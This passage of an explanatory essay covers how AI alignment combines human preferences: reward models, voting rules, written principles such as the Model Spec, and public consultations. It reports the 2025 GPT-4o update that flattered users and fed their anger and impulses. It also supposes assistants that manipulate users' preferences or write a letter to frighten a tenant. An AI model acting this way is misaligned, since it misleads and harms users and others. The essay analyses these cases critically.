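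The reward model can also represent disagreement between raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues had theirs predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. They trained it on comparisons in which some raters had looked for the more helpful answer and others for the less harmful one. They tested it on "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1 per cent of these prompts. When the researchers judged each answer by the bottom of its predicted range, the figure fell to 13.4 per cent. The model's accuracy in recognising helpful answers to harmless prompts fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent.

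Predicting a range didn't help by itself. When the researchers used the middle of the range, the model preferred the harmful answer more often than the ordinary model did (32.1 per cent). The improvement came from caution wherever raters' standards seemed to conflict. The same caution would count against a frank answer that most people want and some strongly dislike.

A reward model that gives each option a single score also can't represent Carla's inability to rank the dam and the wetland, because it must score one higher than the other or both the same. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) think single scores are acceptable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against price. For broader tasks, they suggest models that can leave some options unranked, for example by giving each option a range of scores.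 They also suggest learning a separate score for each value and combining the scores with weights that depend on the situation.

Other methods avoid scores. Halpern and colleagues describe one in which the developer looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a majority vote. In the medical example, the model would always give the frank answer. If raters' preferences formed a cycle like the one among the three budgets, the model would give each of the three answers a third of the time. This reflects the disagreement, but a user who asks once still gets only one answer.

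### Comparing rules on four kinds of decision

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, compared ways of combining preferences using four sets of choices from earlier studies. In the first, people chose which of two patients should get a kidney, based on five facts such as how long each had waited. In the second, nineteen people involved in a food charity chose who should receive donated food. In the third, people in five countries chose between AI answers, and 2,387 of them made enough choices to include. The fourth came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident.

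The researchers estimated how much each person cared about each feature of the options. They then calculated how satisfied everyone would be with a system that followed a given rule, compared with one that picked at random between the two options. One rule was to maximise total satisfaction. Another was to select a person at random for each decision and do what that person would have done.

| Decision | Average comparisons per person | Share of choices the estimates predicted | Total satisfaction lost by following a random person |
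|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 480 | 87.8% | 15.7% |
| AI answers | 57 | 74.5% | 26.0% |
| Donated food | 45 | 79.5% | 31.0% |
| Car accidents | 69 | 60.1% | 41.8% |

Under the random rule, nobody can gain by lying. A person's answer matters only if the system draws that person, and then an honest answer serves them best. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's result on misreporting doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to rules without a random element. The last column shows the loss that comes with this protection. The loss was smaller where majorities were larger on average. In theory it has no limit, since a few people may care enormously about something that most others mildly oppose, but the four data sets contained no such extreme case.

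Wojtowicz and colleagues also proved that ordinary preference training gives each person the same average satisfaction as having a randomly drawn rater answer each question. Their proof assumes that people value options by adding up weighted features, and that the questions in training resemble the ones the system is later asked. The medical example is consistent with both this result and the Borda result. A system that picks between two answers according to the fitted scores chooses B over A 63 per cent of the time, A over C 73 per cent and B over C 82 per cent. Over the three pairs together, it chooses each answer exactly as often as a random rater would. If the developer instead pushes the system to give the top-scoring answer every time, it always gives B.

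With the AI answers, some people were worse off than under random picking, whether the system maximised total satisfaction, used preference training or followed a random person. The researchers therefore set a floor, a minimum level of satisfaction for everyone, and had the system give extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. This protected everyone but lowered average satisfaction, mostly because of a small number of people with unusual preferences. A floor limits what a majority can do to others, like a right that no vote can override.

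The size of these losses is uncertain. Adding up satisfaction requires the comparisons between people that Mises thought impossible. In models of this kind, someone who chooses very consistently also seems to have stronger preferences than someone who wavers. Even in the kidney study, people who saw the same question again changed their answer 6.9 per cent of the time. For car accidents, the estimates predicted choices only a little better than chance, so the 41.8 per cent figure is the least reliable. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should decide how high the floor is.

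### When users rewarded flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Besides giving excessive praise, the updated model confirmed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes this weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. It called this an early assessment and said that several changes that had each looked good alone may have caused the problem together. The thumbs signal was therefore probably part of the cause, but OpenAI's account doesn't show that it would have been enough alone.

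The warning signs before the release were weak. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users, and later called this the wrong decision. It finished the release on 25 April, decided over the following weekend that the model was behaving badly, and began restoring the old version on 28 April.

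OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Users rate an answer moments after reading it, but the harm from bad advice about a job or a marriage may come months later. This resembles the harbour town's preference for money now, except that the sixty households knew about the later loss. Most people who ask whether their business plan is any good want to know whether it will work. If they give a thumbs-up to false praise, they are mistaken about what will help them reach that goal, so the rating is poor evidence of what they want. A thumbs-up does reflect the goal of someone who only wants encouragement and knows the praise is empty.

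OpenAI gave no figures for the harm to users, but Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) later measured some effects of flattery in two experiments with about 1,600 people. Participants who discussed personal conflicts with a flattering AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Ratings collected straight after a conversation would therefore have favoured the AI that made people less willing to repair their relationships.

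OpenAI said it would start testing for flattery before each release and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to stop a release, even when users' ratings look good. It also promised to give more weight to its testers' impressions and to try some updates on volunteers first.

### The user, most users or everyone affected

If a landlord asks for a letter that will frighten an elderly tenant into leaving a flat she has every right to stay in, an AI assistant that serves only its user will write it.

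There is still a good case for serving the individual user in most situations. People usually know their own goals better than a company does, and nobody has to combine users' wishes if each user can get a different answer. For example, one person can have frank medical advice and another cautious advice. OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that a single default can't suit all of the 500 million people who were then using ChatGPT every week.

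The main limit of this approach is that it may badly harm people other than the user, such as the tenant. It can also harm users themselves. Halpern and colleagues warn that a personalised assistant may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already think. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write that an assistant trying to satisfy its user's current preferences may do so by changing them, and that it's hard to say which changes are legitimate.

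Some settings have to be the same for everyone, at least until a user changes them, and following the majority disappoints the fewest users. But a majority of users may have interests that differ from other people's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can produce copyrighted stories, and most of them saying yes. That vote doesn't account for the claims of the writers whose work the model copies. Raters' judgments of harm have a similar weakness. If most raters don't notice an insult to a minority, a model trained on the majority's judgments won't detect it either.

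Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, want everyone affected, including the public at large, to have a say, starting long before preference training. People could help decide whether to build a system for a given purpose, what data it should learn from and what it should aim for. A few people at the developer usually make these decisions now. For example, if a city planned to use software to choose tenants for public housing, residents could reject the plan, whereas raters could only say which of the software's decisions they disliked least.

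The proposal shares the difficulties of the all-affected principle, which sets no clear limit on who is affected. Most people also know little about how developers build such systems, so Bachmann and colleagues suggest public deliberation or representatives with technical knowledge. They accept that some groups should count for more at some stages, and want a democratic process to set these weights, perhaps through a council with expert advisers. But someone must first decide who sits on the council, which is the regress Miller described.

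Dong and colleagues ask which options a society should accept, rather than which one is best, and apply this question to the limits on what AI systems may do. The simplest rule accepts every option that a fixed share of people find acceptable, such as 60 per cent. It applies to each option separately, so adding similar options to the list can't change the result. But if 35 per cent object, the rule treats scattered people with mild doubts the same as a united minority facing a serious threat. Dong and colleagues therefore combine a support threshold with a version of the proportional veto, which makes it harder for a minority to block an option that many people approve of.

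### Written principles

A developer can also write down how its models should behave and train them to follow the document. OpenAI has published such a document, the Model Spec, since 2024. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that publishing the rules lets people examine and criticise them, and that the company revises them as it learns from use and feedback. The flattery episode is a good argument for written principles. The Model Spec already discouraged flattery when many users were rewarding it, so in this case it was a better guide to people's interests than their clicks were.

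However, it didn't prevent the release, because OpenAI's checks didn't include a test for flattery. Written rules also leave a lot to interpretation. OpenAI gives the example of a rule that the model should generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum", which readers could apply in very different ways. More seriously, users and the public didn't choose the people who write the document. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that even developers with a public-spirited mission need to raise money and compete, and they warn of a "tyranny of creator values".

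In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel proposed a way to reduce this dependence on one company's values. He thought that people can't settle which morality is true, and that developers should instead look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept on reflection. These people don't need to agree on their reasons. A Catholic and an atheist may both reject the landlord's request, the Catholic because every person has a sacred dignity and the atheist because fear makes people miserable.

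Gabriel considered several ways to find such principles. One is to look for values that many cultures already share, such as basic human rights. Another is Rawls's idea of choosing principles without knowing one's own place in society. Principles found in these ways are easier to accept than a developer's private opinions, but they may be too general to settle hard cases. For example, people who support both free speech and protection from abuse can still disagree about a particular insult.

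Rawls's method also gives different results depending on how people deal with risk. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, notes that Harsanyi used a similar device and arrived at utilitarianism. In the earlier budget example, people who don't know which group they will belong to pick lower taxes with present spending if they go by the average outcome, and present spending with no deficit if they want to avoid the worst one.

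Neuman wonders whether a language model could help, since it has learned from the writing of many kinds of people but has no class, sex or nationality of its own. He calls this a "view from everywhere". He adds that it may fail, because the model might just average the opinions in its training data, reflect the people and institutions that write the most, or repeat the tolerant language that its later training rewarded.

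### What people would want if they knew more

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, proposed a much more ambitious standard called "coherent extrapolated volition". A very powerful AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought more clearly and had developed further together. It would act only where those wishes agreed.

Yudkowsky's standard applies the idea of informed preference to ends as well as means. The best reason to do this is that people's moral views have often been terrible. A machine permanently set to pursue what most voters wanted in 1800 might have preserved slavery. His standard allows for moral progress without requiring anyone to know in advance what that progress will be.

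But nobody can check the result, because nobody can ask humanity what it would want after centuries of reflection it hasn't done. Helen, by contrast, can say whether she still wants avocados once she learns that they are high in calories. The outcome may also depend on the order in which people learn things, whom they talk to and what counts as thinking more clearly, and the programmers would have to settle all of this. People might also reflect carefully and still disagree. Baron's warning about those who claim to know other people's true goals matters more here, because a powerful AI could act on such a claim everywhere at once.

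Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept informed preferences as a partial solution when someone is learning facts or discovering what they enjoy, but they don't think the idea covers every change of values. A person who becomes a parent or takes up a religious life may come to want different things without being better informed. In that case, the facts don't determine whether an assistant should serve the earlier wishes or the later ones.

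### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI system should aim to meet the standards that suit its role rather than to satisfy preferences. People already expect this of nurses and translators. Similarly, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should do what a good assistant does.

On their account, a good assistant admits it may not know what the user wants. If Carla asks about the river, it helps her understand the options and doesn't pretend one is better for her. It respects the values behind a request and lets them develop without manipulating the user. It also respects other people, so it would try to talk the landlord out of his letter or refuse to write it.

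They believe that much preference training already works like this, although developers describe it differently. Developers often ask raters whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless rather than whether they personally like it. The raters' choices are then evidence of how well answers meet a standard, and a developer may have good reason to look for raters who can judge that better. For example, it could ask people from the groups most likely to suffer a harm to judge it.

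Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think everyone with a stake should negotiate these standards, and that different systems should have different ones. They reject a single powerful AI that adds up all of humanity's preferences and maximises the total, partly because it would face the calculation problem that Mises saw in socialism. They also argue that no developer has an incentive to build an impartial planner. People who can't agree on a ranking of every possible outcome may still agree on a few rules, as drivers with different destinations agree to stop at red lights.

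But people also disagree about roles. Some think a good assistant gives frank medical advice and others think it refers the user to a doctor, so the problem of the 55 and the 45 comes up again. Negotiation also favours people with bargaining power, and an elderly tenant has much less of it than a technology company or an association of landlords. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that where a system affects few outsiders, people who disagree can each use their own system. They also suggest that where agreement fails, systems should follow the rules people would have agreed to. Someone then has to work out those rules, which carries some of the same risks as Yudkowsky's proposal.

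### Asking the public

AI companies have begun to consult the public about the rules their systems should follow. In 2023, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans how an AI should behave. Participants used an online platform called Polis to suggest rules and vote on one another's. They proposed more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes.

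Polis sorts people into groups by how they vote, and its measure of consensus multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose two groups are the same size. If 95 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other support a rule, it scores 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. A second rule, supported by 65 per cent of each group, scores 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42, so it ranks higher, although slightly fewer people support it overall. Like the Nash product, this measure favours proposals that no large group strongly opposes.

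Anthropic's researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a set of principles, and about half of this set overlapped with the company's own. They trained one small model on each set. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias against social groups. Anthropic kept its own principles for its products, but later added one about respecting disabled people that came from the consultation.

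OpenAI consulted about 1,000 people in 19 countries in 2025 (*Collective alignment*, 2025). About a third lived in the United States, and all participants had to be able to read English. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings, but did not vote on rules. OpenAI then had one of its own models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec and compared the two sets of rankings.

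People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent figure is weaker support for the Model Spec than it sounds, because if it counts pairs of answers, random rankings would agree half the time. OpenAI also acknowledged that the model had learned from human preferences in earlier training, which may have affected how it applied the Spec, so some of the agreement could have had nothing to do with the written rules.

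OpenAI turned disagreements into proposals by looking for preferences that many participants shared. In one method, an AI model suggested changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. The researcher saw that participants would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed, but a researcher can't read the answers of a million people.

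OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals. They adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they seemed impractical. They also considered dangers that someone ranking four answers to a single question had no reason to think about, such as the model's use for large-scale political manipulation. Those dangers are a sensible reason not to simply follow the rankings. But OpenAI never asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, or what they would say once they knew about the dangers. It also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the rules that users can't override.
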